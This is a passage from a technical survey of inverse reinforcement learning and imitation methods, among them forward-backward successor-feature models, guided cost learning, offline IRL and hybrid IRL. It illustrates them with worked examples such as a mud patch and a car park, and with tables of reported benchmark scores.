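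The reward-based route assigns each state the reward $\rho_e(s)/\rho(s)$, where $\rho_e$ is the share of the expert's recording in that state. The vector $z$ is then the average of $B$ over the states in the recording, which takes seconds to compute. I wouldn't call this IRL, because it doesn't look for an explanation of the expert's choices. If a driver spends a third of the trip at red lights, for example, waiting at red lights would get a reward. In the mud example, M would get a reward of 0 before any compression because the expert never goes there. That happens to favour the detour, but it would do so even if the expert liked mud almost as much as good ground.

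Finally, the goal-based method sets $z = B(s_{t+10})$ at each step, so the agent always heads for the state ten steps ahead in the recording. This doesn't produce a reward for the task or a policy that we can use after the recording ends. But it can copy behaviour that no fixed reward would produce, such as a simulated walker holding a series of yoga poses.

### Seconds instead of hours

Pirotta and colleagues tested these methods on 21 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. The exploration data came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The maze had 10,000 trajectories and the other environments had 5,000 each. The experts were agents trained on the true rewards, and each method received one demonstration. The scores below are returns as a percentage of the expert's,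 averaged over the tasks.

| Method | What it yields | Score | Time per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning from scratch | Policy | 30.9% | 3 h 14 min |
| TD3-IL (offline learning with reward 1 for expert data and 0 for the rest) | Policy, from a preset reward | 70.0% | 7 h 3 min |
| DemoDICE (offline occupancy matching) | Policy | 11.9% | 12 h 59 min |
| FB, cloning | Policy and reward | 68.2% | 1 min |
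| FB, feature matching | Policy and reward | 50.9% | 3 min |
| FB, reward-based | Policy and preset reward | 68.8% | Under 5 s |
| FB, goal-based | Policy for one recording | 76.6% | Under 5 s |

The times don't include pretraining, so the method saves time only if we want to imitate many behaviours in the same environment. The comparison also favours FB somewhat. Pirotta and colleagues tuned the FB models using the true rewards of all the tasks in each environment, but tuned each offline method on only one representative task. DemoDICE and similar methods also do much better when the exploration data include some expert behaviour, which RND data don't.

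More demonstrations helped ordinary cloning a lot, bringing it to 76.0% with 100 demonstrations, but hardly improved the FB methods. Pirotta and colleagues think errors in the pretrained model limit the FB methods. If none of the model's policies is quite right, more demonstrations can only help identify the best of them more reliably.

Some tasks also had poor results that the averages don't show. On the cheetah's running task, the reward-based route scored 303 against the expert's 911, and the offline methods scored 214 or less. The exploration data probably contained very little fast running. One of the maze tasks penalises travelling anticlockwise, so the expert takes the long way round. The expert scored 666 there, the cloning route 156 and the reward-based route −77. The reward-based agent presumably scored so low because it often took the short way to the place where the expert spent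 most of its time.

The cloning approach makes better use of the expert's choices, but its results depend heavily on where the search starts. It scored 68.2% when the search started from the reward-based $z$ and 19.1% when it started from a random one. Anyone using it for IRL should probably try several starting points and compare how well the resulting policies predict held-out actions.

In another test, the recordings began with the body already walking or running, but the learner could start in any position, including lying on the floor. The FB methods lost between 2% and 22% of their scores, with the reward-based method almost unaffected. The recordings never showed the body getting up, but the model had learned how to do that from the exploration data. It mattered little here how the expert would value lying on the floor, since walking requires getting up anyway.

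All these tests measured the policies' returns under the expert's dynamics, so they don't show how close the implied rewards $r_z$ were to the true ones.

### Matching the expert without pretraining

Successor representations can also help when we have only one behaviour to imitate and don't want to pretrain a large model. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, let the learner practise in the simulator with the demonstration at hand. The algorithm estimates the successor features of the expert, $\psi_E$, and of the learner, $\psi_\pi$, both from the starting states, and uses their difference as a temporary reward:

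$$r(s) \propto \phi(s)\cdot(\psi_E - \psi_\pi).$$

Among all weight vectors of a given length, this one best separates the expert from the learner. The algorithm improves the policy slightly under this reward, recomputes the difference and repeats. It learns the features $\phi$ at the same time.

Suppose the driver always takes the longer road, with successor features of (0, 7.29) for grass and exit, while the learner crosses the grass, with (0.9, 8.1). Subtracting the learner's features from the driver's gives (−0.9, −0.81), so the temporary reward penalises exits as well as grass. The longer road still correctly scores higher than the grass, but a learner trained on this reward for long would stop going to the exit. Its successor features would then be (0, 0), and the new difference of (0, 7.29) would push it back towards the exit. The temporary reward corrects the learner's current behaviour,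 and we shouldn't read it as the driver's preferences.

Once the learner matches the expert, the difference is zero and no reward is left. The method therefore yields only a policy, although the title mentions inverse reinforcement learning. It needs only the expert's states, so it can learn from data such as motion capture, which doesn't record actions. On ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, Jain and colleagues report an average return 16% higher than that of competing methods.

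Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, do the reverse and produce a reward without a policy. They fit a successor representation (here, successor features that include the action) to the demonstrations alone and use its length as the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \|\psi_E(s,a)\|_2.$$

An offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then find a policy for this reward. On standard robot datasets, the resulting policies were competitive with policies trained on the true rewards.

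The length is large where the expert's future contains many frequently occurring features. It is therefore closer to a measure of how typical a state and action are than of how much the expert likes them. If we ignore actions and scaling, the car that crosses the grass would get a reward of about 8.2 on the road and 9.1 on the grass. The grass scores higher, even if the driver dislikes it, because it is one step closer to the exit, where the car stays.

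A neural network may also give high rewards to states it has never seen. To prevent this, Azad and colleagues add small random changes to the expert's states and actions and train the network to give the altered versions less reward the further they are from the originals. This is sensible when the aim is to stay near the demonstrations. But the designer chooses the distance measure and the rate of decay, so the penalty would apply equally to a ditch and to a good lane that the driver did not use. The method also works only near the demonstrations, and Azad and colleagues warn that an agent exploring a simulator could find distant states whose rewards are still far too high.

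### Blurred rewards

A vector of 50 or 100 numbers can't represent everything an expert might care about. The features in $B$ mostly capture broad, long-range patterns in the dynamics, such as which part of a maze a state is in, so projecting a reward onto them removes fine detail. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) calls this "reward blurring".

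For example, suppose the features can distinguish ten-metre stretches of verge, but not single metres. In one stretch, a ditch one metre wide has a reward of −10, and the other nine metres have a reward of 0. If the exploration data cover the stretch evenly, the best approximation is −1 for every metre. A car that has to cross the verge then has no reason to avoid the ditch more than the rest of the stretch.

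Blurring is a bigger problem when we infer the reward from behaviour. Suppose a driver often crosses the nine safe metres but never the ditch. The model has to give all ten metres the same reward, so the safe crossings count as evidence that the ditch is harmless too.

The features also group states by how agents reach them, which may have little to do with how the expert judges them. A bus lane and the lane beside it have almost identical physics, and a car can get to either from the same places, so their $B$ vectors are likely to be similar in a small model. If so, the reward inferred from a recording of someone driving in the ordinary lane will be nearly as high in the bus lane. Training on a practice task that penalised bus lanes would have taught the network to distinguish the two, but reward-free exploration provides little training signal for this.

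Cetin and colleagues reduce blurring by computing $z$ in stages. The first block of features gives a rough description, $z_1 = \mathbb{E}[r(s)B_1(s)]$. The next block depends on the result, $z_2 = \mathbb{E}[r(s)B_2(s,z_1)]$. If $z_1$ indicates that the reward lies in the top-left corner, $B_2$ can use its capacity to describe that corner in detail. Computing $z$ in stages improved returns by about 15% in tests where a robot arm had to reach precise positions. It made little difference in most other tests, which they take as a sign that something else, perhaps limited exploration, was constraining performance.

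Avoiding the problem entirely would require an exact representation. Zheng and colleagues prove that for rewards on state-action pairs, this requires the number of features $d$ to be at least the number of pairs, because the successor measure of any policy is a full-rank matrix and the product of $F$ and $B$ has rank at most $d$. The 128 by 128 grid would need 65,536 features, as many as there are unknown rewards. With continuous states and actions, no finite number is enough.

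With fewer features, there is always some non-zero reward for which $\mathbb{E}[rB]$ is zero, so the model gives it $z = 0$, the same as no reward. Multiplying this reward by a million makes the error in predicted value a million times larger, but $z$ remains zero. This helps explain why Zheng and colleagues find that these errors can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. But these are worst cases. Compression may preserve a preference for a certain speed well, but it is more likely to lose a penalty for one small, dangerous place.

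They also question whether the training converges in general. $F$ determines the policies, and the policies determine the successor measures that $F$ should predict, so the target moves whenever the network improves. The usual proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply, and the question remains open. In a test with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the correct successor measures, the predictions still had an error of about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

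Their simpler alternative, one-step FB, fits the successor measure only for the policy that collected the data. It then chooses the actions that look best if that policy takes over afterwards. In the three-state test its errors fell below one ten-millionth, although it was predicting something easier. It also scored higher than ordinary FB in eight of ten larger domains, including 645 against 246 for the four-legged robot, but several of the other gains were very small. In IRL, the drawback is that a policy with only one step of improvement may be far from optimal for its reward. An expert who plans several steps ahead might then match none of the available policies, whatever reward we try.

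### What the exploration data contain

The training loss uses a prediction of what would happen after $a'$, the action that $\pi_z$ prefers in the next state. If the data contain no similar action there, the prediction is a guess, and the policy may prefer the action precisely because the guess is too optimistic. So the method needs exploration data with good coverage of the policies it learns.

Cetin and colleagues compared two kinds of training data for four simulated bodies. One came from RND. The other, called MOOD, pooled the trajectories of agents learning a few ordinary tasks, such as walking and running. Models trained on MOOD were much better for all four bodies. The difference was especially clear for the humanoid, because RND rarely gets such a complicated body to do anything useful.

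Even with MOOD, ordinary FB scored close to zero on the humanoid. FB also needed advantage weighting, which trains the policy on recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher estimated value. This keeps the policy near actions whose consequences are in the data. On one standard dataset for a two-legged walker, advantage weighting raised the score from 0.5 to 80.5. But it made results worse on RND data, where many of the recorded actions aren't worth copying. Cetin and colleagues recommend training several versions and checking them on a few validation tasks, so the designer still needs some known rewards.

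The MOOD data also reflect the designer's preferences, because the agents that produced them pursued rewards the designer chose. A model trained on these data gets more examples of the behaviours the designer thought of than of other behaviours. This is a milder form of the problem with practice tasks, since the rewards affect which states and actions the model can represent accurately but don't directly determine the features.

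One possible remedy for poor coverage is to learn the features without using any policy. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, train the features to predict the features of the states that follow a recorded series of actions. This training alone makes the features of different states more alike, so they add a penalty that keeps those features distinct. They report that the resulting models still work on low-coverage data where earlier methods do badly.

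### A humanoid in simulation

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the FB method to a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The program explored thousands of copies of the simulator in parallel instead of relying on a fixed dataset. It also used 40 long motion-capture recordings of people. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell the robot's movements from the recorded ones, rewarded the policies for moving like a person. Penalties discouraged unsafe behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

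The resulting model converts a reward, a pose or a recorded motion into one or more $z$ vectors. To follow a recording, it sums $B$ over the next few recorded states at every step. This is similar to the goal-based method, so it produces a policy but no reward. In simulation, the model could also follow many of 175 motions from a different collection, and the same model then controlled the real robot.

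The method handled rewards less reliably. Li and colleagues compared it with an idealised version that had full information about the robot's state and always trained and ran under the same physics. The practical version was 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximising rewards. Estimating $z_r$ from a random sample of states may be part of the problem. For one of the two rewards the team examined closely, some samples led to policies that performed very badly.

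The motion data and penalties make the model much more useful for controlling a robot, but they complicate IRL. Each policy now maximises $r_z$ plus a reward for moving like a person, minus the safety penalties. Suppose we fit $z$ to an expert that keeps its knees slightly bent. If all the model's policies already bend their knees because of the motion data, the fitted policy can reproduce this behaviour even if $r_z$ doesn't reward it. A designer who then used $r_z$ alone to train another robot could get one that walks with straight legs.

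## Fitting a reward to expert and exploration data together

A designer can also skip the pretrained features and fit a reward network to expert demonstrations and simulated runs together. Training raises the reward where the expert went and lowers it where only the simulated runs went. Away from the expert's path, the fitted reward therefore depends on which simulated runs the program uses and how it weights them.

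### Expert average minus learner average

Gleave and Toyer derive the usual training rule from the probability of the expert's recorded actions. As before, a soft-optimal policy has $\log\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The immediate reward in $Q(s,a)$ is now the network's output $r_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. When we add these terms up along a demonstration, discounting the later ones, the values of all the states after the first cancel:

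$$\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) \approx \sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0).$$

So the program looks for a reward under which the expert collected a lot, compared with what a soft-optimal agent could expect from the same start. Raising the reward of a state-action pair raises $V(s_0)$ in proportion to how often the current soft-optimal policy visits that pair. The gradient of the average log-likelihood $L$ is therefore

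$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If every state-action pair has its own reward, the derivative with respect to $r(s,a)$ is the expert's occupancy of that pair minus the learner's. The reward rises for pairs the expert visits more often than the learner and falls for pairs the learner visits more often. Where neither goes, the derivative is zero and the reward keeps its starting value. Adding a regulariser that penalises large rewards moves the reward there to the value that minimises the penalty, usually zero. In a neural network, states share parameters, so rewards for unvisited pairs also shift, but the shift depends on the network's design and not on anything the expert did there.

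The approximation in the first formula uses the state that actually came next instead of an average over possible next states, so it is reliable only with many demonstrations. With only a few, chance can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose an expert takes the short path on all five recorded trips, with a one in five chance of slipping into the mud each time. About a third of the time, the expert never slips. The recordings then contain no mud, so the update lowers the mud's reward $m$, although the expert accepted the risk on every trip. If the current policy takes the short path half the time, the derivative with respect to $m$ is −0.9 per trip when it should be +0.9. A program with simulated transitions can avoid this error by averaging over the possible outcomes of the expert's recorded choices.

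### A hundred trips to the left

Now take the original mud example, with 100 demonstrations that all go left to the good ground G. A trip to the right spends 9 discounted steps in the mud, so if the learner's policy goes right with probability $p$, the gradient of the total log-likelihood with respect to $m$ is

$$100\,(0 - 9p) = -900p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{9(1-m)}}.$$

A soft-optimal policy never has $p = 0$, so the gradient is always negative and $m$ decreases toward minus infinity. It decreases very slowly, because $p$ shrinks as $m$ falls. In practice, the final value of $m$ depends on when the designer stops the program.

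With a penalty of $\lambda m^2/2$, the fit settles where $900p = -\lambda m$. The table shows the results for the same 100 demonstrations under different training choices. The runs without a penalty start at $m = 0$ and change $m$ by 0.01 times the gradient at each step.

| Training choice | Fitted $m$ |
|---|---|
| No penalty, 10,000 steps | −0.51 |
| No penalty, 1,000,000 steps | −1.02 |
| Penalty $\lambda m^2/2$ with $\lambda = 1$ | −0.06 |
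| Penalty $\lambda m^2/2$ with $\lambda = 0.01$ | −0.38 |
| Penalty $\lambda(m+1)^2/2$ with $\lambda = 1$ | −1.00 |

These values would be the same whether the expert's true $m$ was 0, −1 or −100, because all three experts would almost certainly go left 100 times in a row. Moving $m$ from 0 to minus infinity makes the recorded trips only 1.2% more probable. The trips do support an upper limit on $m$ of about 0.61, with 95% confidence.

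More data of the same kind can make the problem harder to notice. The fit depends only on the ratio of demonstrations to $\lambda$, so 10,000 trips to the left with $\lambda = 1$ also give −0.38. As data came in, the estimate would fall from −0.06 to −0.38 because a flat likelihood can quickly overcome a weak penalty, but an analyst watching it might think the program was learning how bad the mud is.

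The choice of penalty can determine what the robot does. When the robot slips on the short path one time in twenty, that path is better if $m$ is above −1. Under both penalties centred on zero, the robot takes the short path. Without a penalty, the program would switch to the detour after about 810,000 steps. The quadratic penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, so the designer should choose its centre as deliberately as any other prior. Zero is a poor default if unfamiliar ground is usually bad in this application.

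### Estimating the learner's average from samples

Computing the learner's average exactly would mean solving a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Exploration data offer a cheaper estimate. In an environment without chance, a soft-optimal agent follows trajectory $\tau$ with probability $\exp(R(\tau))/Z$, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. The normalising term $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R(\tau))$ over all trajectories, which is usually too many to list. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from $N$ trajectories drawn from some other distribution $q$:

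$$Z \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(R(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

(The original formula uses costs, which are negative rewards.) The learner's average in the gradient becomes an average over the samples, weighted by $w_j$. A run into a place with low reward under the current estimate gets little weight, and a run that the explorer rarely makes gets extra weight to compensate for its rarity.

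The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on $q$. Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias and colleagues introduced in 2011, draws trajectories uniformly, and this works well in the mud example. If $m$ is currently 0, the learner should go right once in 8,104 trips. A thousand uniform samples include about 500 trips into the mud and give an estimate of this rate to within about 6%. A thousand runs of the learner's own policy would contain no trip into the mud 88% of the time, and the estimated gradient for $m$ would then be zero.

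Uniform sampling fails in longer tasks because random trajectories rarely resemble good behaviour. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each step offers two options, one with a reward one unit higher than the other. By the usual measure of effective sample size, a thousand uniform samples are equivalent to about 21 samples from the soft-optimal policy. With 100 steps, a handful of the thousand samples carry most of the weight, so the estimate varies greatly between batches.

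Guided cost learning reduces this variance by improving $q$ during training. In each round, the program draws trajectories from its current controller, updates the reward using all the trajectories collected so far, and then improves the controller slightly under the new reward. The controller approaches the soft-optimal policy, which is the best distribution for estimating $Z$. Because the samples come from many versions of the controller, the program computes each sample's weight from the average of those versions' densities. The method works with unknown dynamics and neural-network rewards, and Finn and colleagues used it to teach a real robot to place a dish gently in a rack.

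But the best distribution for learning about the mud differs from the best one for estimating $Z$. As the controller improves, it enters the mud less often, so the samples provide less information about how often it should. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that a few demonstrations aren't enough to learn a good global cost for some complex tasks, and suggest keeping the learned policy then. This is sensible if we only want to repeat the task, but it doesn't help if we want to use the reward elsewhere.

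They also found that training on small batches could drive the loss to minus infinity unless they added the demonstrations to the samples. In the mud example, if every sample in a batch goes right, the program can raise the reward in G without limit, so the demonstrations score better and better while the estimate of $Z$ doesn't change. Including the demonstrations among the samples prevents this, but $m$ still drifts, because the loss per demonstration is then $\log(1+e^{9(m-1)})$, which approaches its lower bound of zero only as $m$ goes to minus infinity.

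### Exploration data are not bad examples

Training a network to score the expert's data above the exploration data still requires the weights. Earlier methods dropped them, and Finn and colleagues show that this makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent and fails to recover good costs.

Without weights, the fitted $m$ in the mud example depends on how often the explorer goes right, which has nothing to do with the expert. Suppose half of the exploration runs go right. The unweighted gradient for $m$ is then $100\,(0 - 4.5) = -450$, however low $m$ already is, so with $\lambda = 1$ the fit settles at −450 instead of −0.06. If only one run in ten went right, it would settle at −90.

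The weighted version lowers the mud's reward only to the extent that the current reward would lead a soft-optimal agent into the mud. This rests on a narrower and more reasonable inference, that the expert could have entered the mud and would have done so more often if the reward there were that high. The exploration data therefore set an upper limit on the mud's reward and have almost no influence once the reward falls below that limit.

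The opposite mistake is to put mediocre data on the expert's side of the comparison. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that the program would then treat the mediocre behaviour as optimal.

Non-expert data can be very useful because they show how to get from one state to another, even if they aren't examples of good or bad behavior. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise et al., 2025) gives expert transitions a reward of 1 and all other transitions a reward of 0. It then runs offline reinforcement learning on the combined data, so a non-expert transition can still have a high value if it leads to expert ones. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent on the expert's path earns 1 per step forever, being on the path has a value of 10. A non-expert transition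 that leads back to the path then has a value of 9, despite its own reward of 0.

The RISE method used a narrow set of expert demonstrations and a larger amount of undirected play to train a policy that assembles two pieces in simulation. The policy succeeded 70.7% of the time from a wide range of starting positions, compared with 14.7% for copying the expert alone and 2.0% for copying all the data. A standard offline algorithm with the same labels reached only 16.3%, so the labels alone were not enough. Two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state in a continuous space, so RISE also smooths the policy across similar states to let it switch from one recording to another.

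These labels are a good way to return a robot to the expert's path, but they don't estimate what the expert wants. Mud and a harmless patch of gravel both get 0, so if two routes back are equally long, the robot has no reason to prefer the one without mud.

### Conservative fitting when the data are fixed

If the designer has only logged data, errors in the fitted dynamics model can make the learner infer dislikes that the expert doesn't have. Suppose driving on the verge is slow, but the model predicts that a car can drive there at full speed. The learner takes this shortcut in simulation and the expert never did, so the update lowers the reward for the verge. We would then wrongly conclude that the expert dislikes the verge.

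Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, discourage the learner from using parts of the model that may be wrong. They first fit several neural networks to the logged transitions. They then alternate between improving the learner's policy inside the model and updating the reward with the usual gradient. The policy maximises

$$r_\theta(s,a) + U(s,a)$$

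plus the entropy bonus, where $U$ is a negative number that grows in size with the model's uncertainty. In one version, it is minus the largest spread that any of the networks predicts for the next state.

The penalty prevents false dislikes, but it also changes what the fitted reward means. The policy fitted to the expert's behaviour acts on $r_\theta + U$, so the penalty accounts for some of the expert's reluctance. Suppose the log barely covers the mud and $U$ is −1 per step there. If the true $m$ is 0 and there are enough demonstrations to measure how rarely the expert goes right, the best fit has $m - 1 = 0$, so the fitted $m$ is 1 and mud is worth as much as good ground. If the demonstrations are only 100 trips to the left and $\lambda = 1$, the fitted $m$ stays within 0.00002 of zero, because the penalty already keeps the learner out of the mud. In either case, a designer who takes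 the reward to a better simulator and drops $U$ also removes much of the reason for avoiding mud.

This bias is small where the log is dense, and Zeng and colleagues' guarantee applies when the log has enough transitions for every state-action pair the expert visits. The log doesn't have to cover the whole space, which makes data collection much easier. An exactly soft-optimal expert visits every reachable pair, but errors still count only in proportion to the expert's visits. However, the guarantee concerns how well the fitted reward predicts the expert's actions, not how close it is to the true reward. When the true $m$ is −1, an average log-likelihood within 0.001 of the best possible is compatible with any $m$ below about 0.23.

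CLARE (Yue and colleagues, 2023) also fits a dynamics model. According to Zeng and colleagues, it trains a policy to match the visits in all the collected data, both expert and non-expert. This keeps the policy where the model is reliable, but when expert data are a small share of the total, the policy mostly imitates the non-expert data.

A model of the dynamics isn't essential. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, learns the values $Q(s,a)$ directly from the log and adds a penalty to the training loss:

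$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{log}})\Big],$$

where $a_{\text{log}}$ is the recorded action and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes down the values of actions that are missing from the log, which the program might otherwise overestimate. The reward then comes from a regression on $Q(s,a) - \gamma\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')$. Park uses regression because the likelihood of the expert's actions doesn't depend on the reward while $Q$ is fixed, so its gradient would be zero.

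The expression in brackets equals $-\log\pi(a_{\text{log}} \mid s)$ for the soft policy that $Q$ defines, so the penalty is behaviour cloning in another form. It is also the source of most changes to the learned reward. If $Q$ fitted the current reward perfectly, the regression would return that reward unchanged, so any change not caused by fitting error must come from the penalty. When a log mixes good and clumsy driving, the penalty favours the recorded actions from both.

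Park tested the finished reward by training a new agent on it in the simulator. This is a harder test than scoring the policy learned alongside the reward, because the new agent could stray from the expert's path. With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML did best on three of four simulated robots. ValueDICE, an imitation method, did slightly better on the fourth, HalfCheetah.

*OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward and the dynamics model together. The reward $r(s,s')$ scores a transition from one state to the next. Training raises the reward for recorded transitions and lowers it for those the model predicts after the same expert actions, with a penalty of $r^2/2$. The model learns to produce transitions with high rewards while keeping its predictions varied. Because the recorded and predicted transitions both follow actions the expert chose, the reward network can learn which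 outcomes of those actions look realistic, but training never compares those actions with the ones the expert turned down. For transitions in neither group, the penalty favours a reward of zero.

An extended version, OffSim+, adds a second dataset from a worse policy and trains the reward so that the expert data's average exceeds the second dataset's by a margin. The designer thus comes close to setting in advance how much worse the second dataset is rated. On HalfCheetah, where rewards lie between −1 and 1, Ahn and colleagues chose a margin of 0.8 for medium-quality data. The average reward was 0.998 for the expert data and 0.180 for the medium data, and the chosen margin largely explains the difference of 0.818. The robot's performance gives little guidance on the right margin, since scores stayed between 11,459 and 11,678 for every margin from 0 to 1.8.

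Both Ahn and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues report scores on HalfCheetah with a mixture of expert and medium data:

| Method | Zeng and colleagues' tests | Ahn and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4,472 | 2,426 |
| CLARE | 623 | 4,770 |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 11,231 | 9,468 |
| OffSim+ | not tested | 11,620 |
| The expert | 12,175 | 12,174 |

CLARE did nearly eight times better in Ahn and colleagues' tests than in the other set. Half of the 20,000 transitions in Ahn and colleagues' tests came from the expert, which fits the explanation that CLARE performs poorly when expert data are scarce. The ranking of these methods can depend heavily on the data mixture. Zeng and colleagues' method, which nearly matched the expert here, did worse than behaviour cloning on another robot, Hopper, when the additional data were of medium quality.

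All these scores come from the expert's own environment. Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned from one dataset to label the transitions in another. An agent trained on those labels did about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the second dataset, but the robot and its dynamics were the same in both datasets.

### Keeping the search near the expert

When a simulator is available, the learner's search usually takes the most computation. Suppose a task consists of 20 left-or-right choices and the candidate reward is zero except at the end of one route. The learner may have to try about a million routes to find it, and the next update may move the reward to a different route. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) consider this search wasteful because most of those routes look nothing like the expert's.

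Their alternative is to require only that the learner keep up with the expert. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects under reward $f$. In round $k$ of $K$, the program picks a reward $f_k$ that separates the expert from the learner, and the learner responds with a policy $\pi_k$. If $\bar\pi$ is the mixture of all these policies and $r$ is the true reward, then

$$J(\pi_E,r) - J(\bar\pi,r) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_E,f_k) - J(\pi_k,f_k)\big] + \delta_K,$$

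where $\delta_K$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The true reward is one of the candidates. If the program keeps looking for a candidate on which the learner falls behind, and the learner keeps catching up, it can't be far behind on the true one. The learner never has to find the best policy for any $f_k$.

Swamy and colleagues had already used the same idea when they restarted the learner from the expert's states. Ren and colleagues' two hybrid methods, HyPE and HyPER, don't need a simulator that allows such restarts. HyPE mixes the expert's transitions with the learner's own when it estimates values, so the learner sees good states without having to find them. HyPER fits a dynamics model to the same mixture and restarts the learner from expert states inside the model.

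On simulated walking robots, HyPE and HyPER reached the expert's level with less interaction than the competing methods. HyPER ran for 150,000 steps, while the model-free methods ran for a million. In a large maze where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, every earlier interactive method tested scored zero. HyPER beat behaviour cloning there. HyPE matched HyPER when it was allowed restarts in the real environment, but it needed about ten times as much interaction.

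These methods can leave errors in the reward that a full search would expose. Suppose the reward network wrongly assigns a huge reward to a car park that lies a specific sequence of 20 turns away from the expert's route. A full search would eventually find the car park, and the learner would start driving there. The next update would then lower the car park's reward, because the learner goes there and the expert doesn't. A learner that only has to do as well as the expert may never find the car park, in which case the error remains. The program can still return an excellent policy for the original task. But if someone uses the reward to train an agent in another town, where a similar car park is nearby, that agent will drive to it.

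The demanding part of the search also checked the reward. It could establish that car parks aren't worth the drive, since otherwise the expert would have gone, though not how much the expert likes them. Restricting the search loses these upper limits for everything far from the expert's path. The expert may also not be optimal under the final reward $f_K$. Ren and colleagues point out that the expert only has to score higher than the learner under each candidate, and some other policy may score higher still. A reward under which the expert isn't optimal lies outside the feasible set, so a stronger planner could use it to find behaviour that the expert would reject, even in the original environment.

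This loss is likely to be greatest where restarts help most. When Swamy and colleagues mixed expert restarts with ordinary starts, a restart probability of one half worked best for walking robots, while restarting from expert states every time worked best in the maze. Because exploration is hard in the maze, staying near the expert saves the most computation there, but it also leaves the largest part of the space unchecked. If the designer wants to keep the reward, it would be sensible to use some of the saved computation for runs from ordinary starts.

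Exploration data can make those runs more efficient. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues restart the learner from logged states of a non-expert policy but leave the log out of the reward update, so the logged behaviour doesn't count as good or bad. They designed this for learners that can't copy the expert. In one test, they blocked the expert's route through a maze, forcing the learner to find another. Their method was the only interactive one that solved the maze, because the logged states lay along a route the learner could take. The choice of restart states also matters. In a larger maze, restarting from the expert's short trajectories worked about as well as using all of them, while restarting from the long ones failed.

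The same technique could restore some of the missing checks. If the log contains states on the way to the car park, the learner can practise the last turning first and work backwards to the usual starting point. It would then find the car park without trying a million routes, and the reward update would correct the error.

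## Choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates

Finding the car park in simulation only puts an upper limit on its reward. To learn more, we can move the car park next to the expert's usual route in the simulator and record another drive. The expert's reward stays the same, but the expert now has a choice that wasn't available in the original town.

Changing the dynamics can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed to estimate a reward. In the original mud example, with a soft-optimal expert and $m = -1$, estimating $m$ with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 81 million demonstrations. If we alter the simulator so that one action leads to bare ground, where the reward is 0, and the other leads to mud with probability $q$ and to good ground otherwise, the safe action is worth 0 and the risky one is worth $9(1 - q + qm)$. When $q = 0.5$ and $m = -1$, both actions are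 worth 0, so the expert takes each half the time, and about 20 demonstrations give the same precision.

But we have to choose $q$ well. At $q = 0.1$ the same expert almost always takes the risk, and we would need about 166,000 demonstrations. The best $q$ depends on $m$, the number we are trying to find, so it makes sense to choose each environment based on the earlier demonstrations. With a fully optimal expert, we learn from each choice only whether $m$ is above or below $-(1-q)/q$. This threshold is −1 when $q$ is 0.5 and −0.5 when $q$ is two thirds.

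In free design, the designer can set $q$ to any value. More often there is a finite list of environments, such as twenty versions of a driving simulator. Many video games instead generate levels at random, which amounts to a prior distribution over environments. If the environments come from a list, we can ask for a reward that works even in the worst one. A random generator can nearly always produce some level where the reward works badly, so we would usually settle for good average performance on new levels.

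### Free design and repeated IRL

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how much a learner can find out about the reward when it designs the tasks itself. The paper splits the reward into an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as a driver's courtesy towards pedestrians, and a known part specific to each task, such as successful parallel parking. The learner has to infer the unknown part.

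In this construction, one reference state has a reward of 0. In every other state, the expert can either stay forever or move permanently to the reference state. In each round, the learner sets a task reward in each state and checks whether an optimal expert stays. If the expert's own reward in a state is $m$ and the task reward there is $R$, the expert stays when $m + R$ is above 0. Each round halves the range of possible values for $m$. If the expert's own rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven rounds are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

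That result depends on a generous definition of a demonstration, in which each one reveals the expert's choice from every starting state. On the grid of 128 by 128 cells, seven demonstrations contain almost 115,000 choices. The expert must also weigh the designer's points against personal dislikes on a single scale, and a driver may find it unnatural to say how many points would make up for sitting in mud. Amin and colleagues note that changing only the environment, as with the slip probability above, also works. This avoids the need for points.

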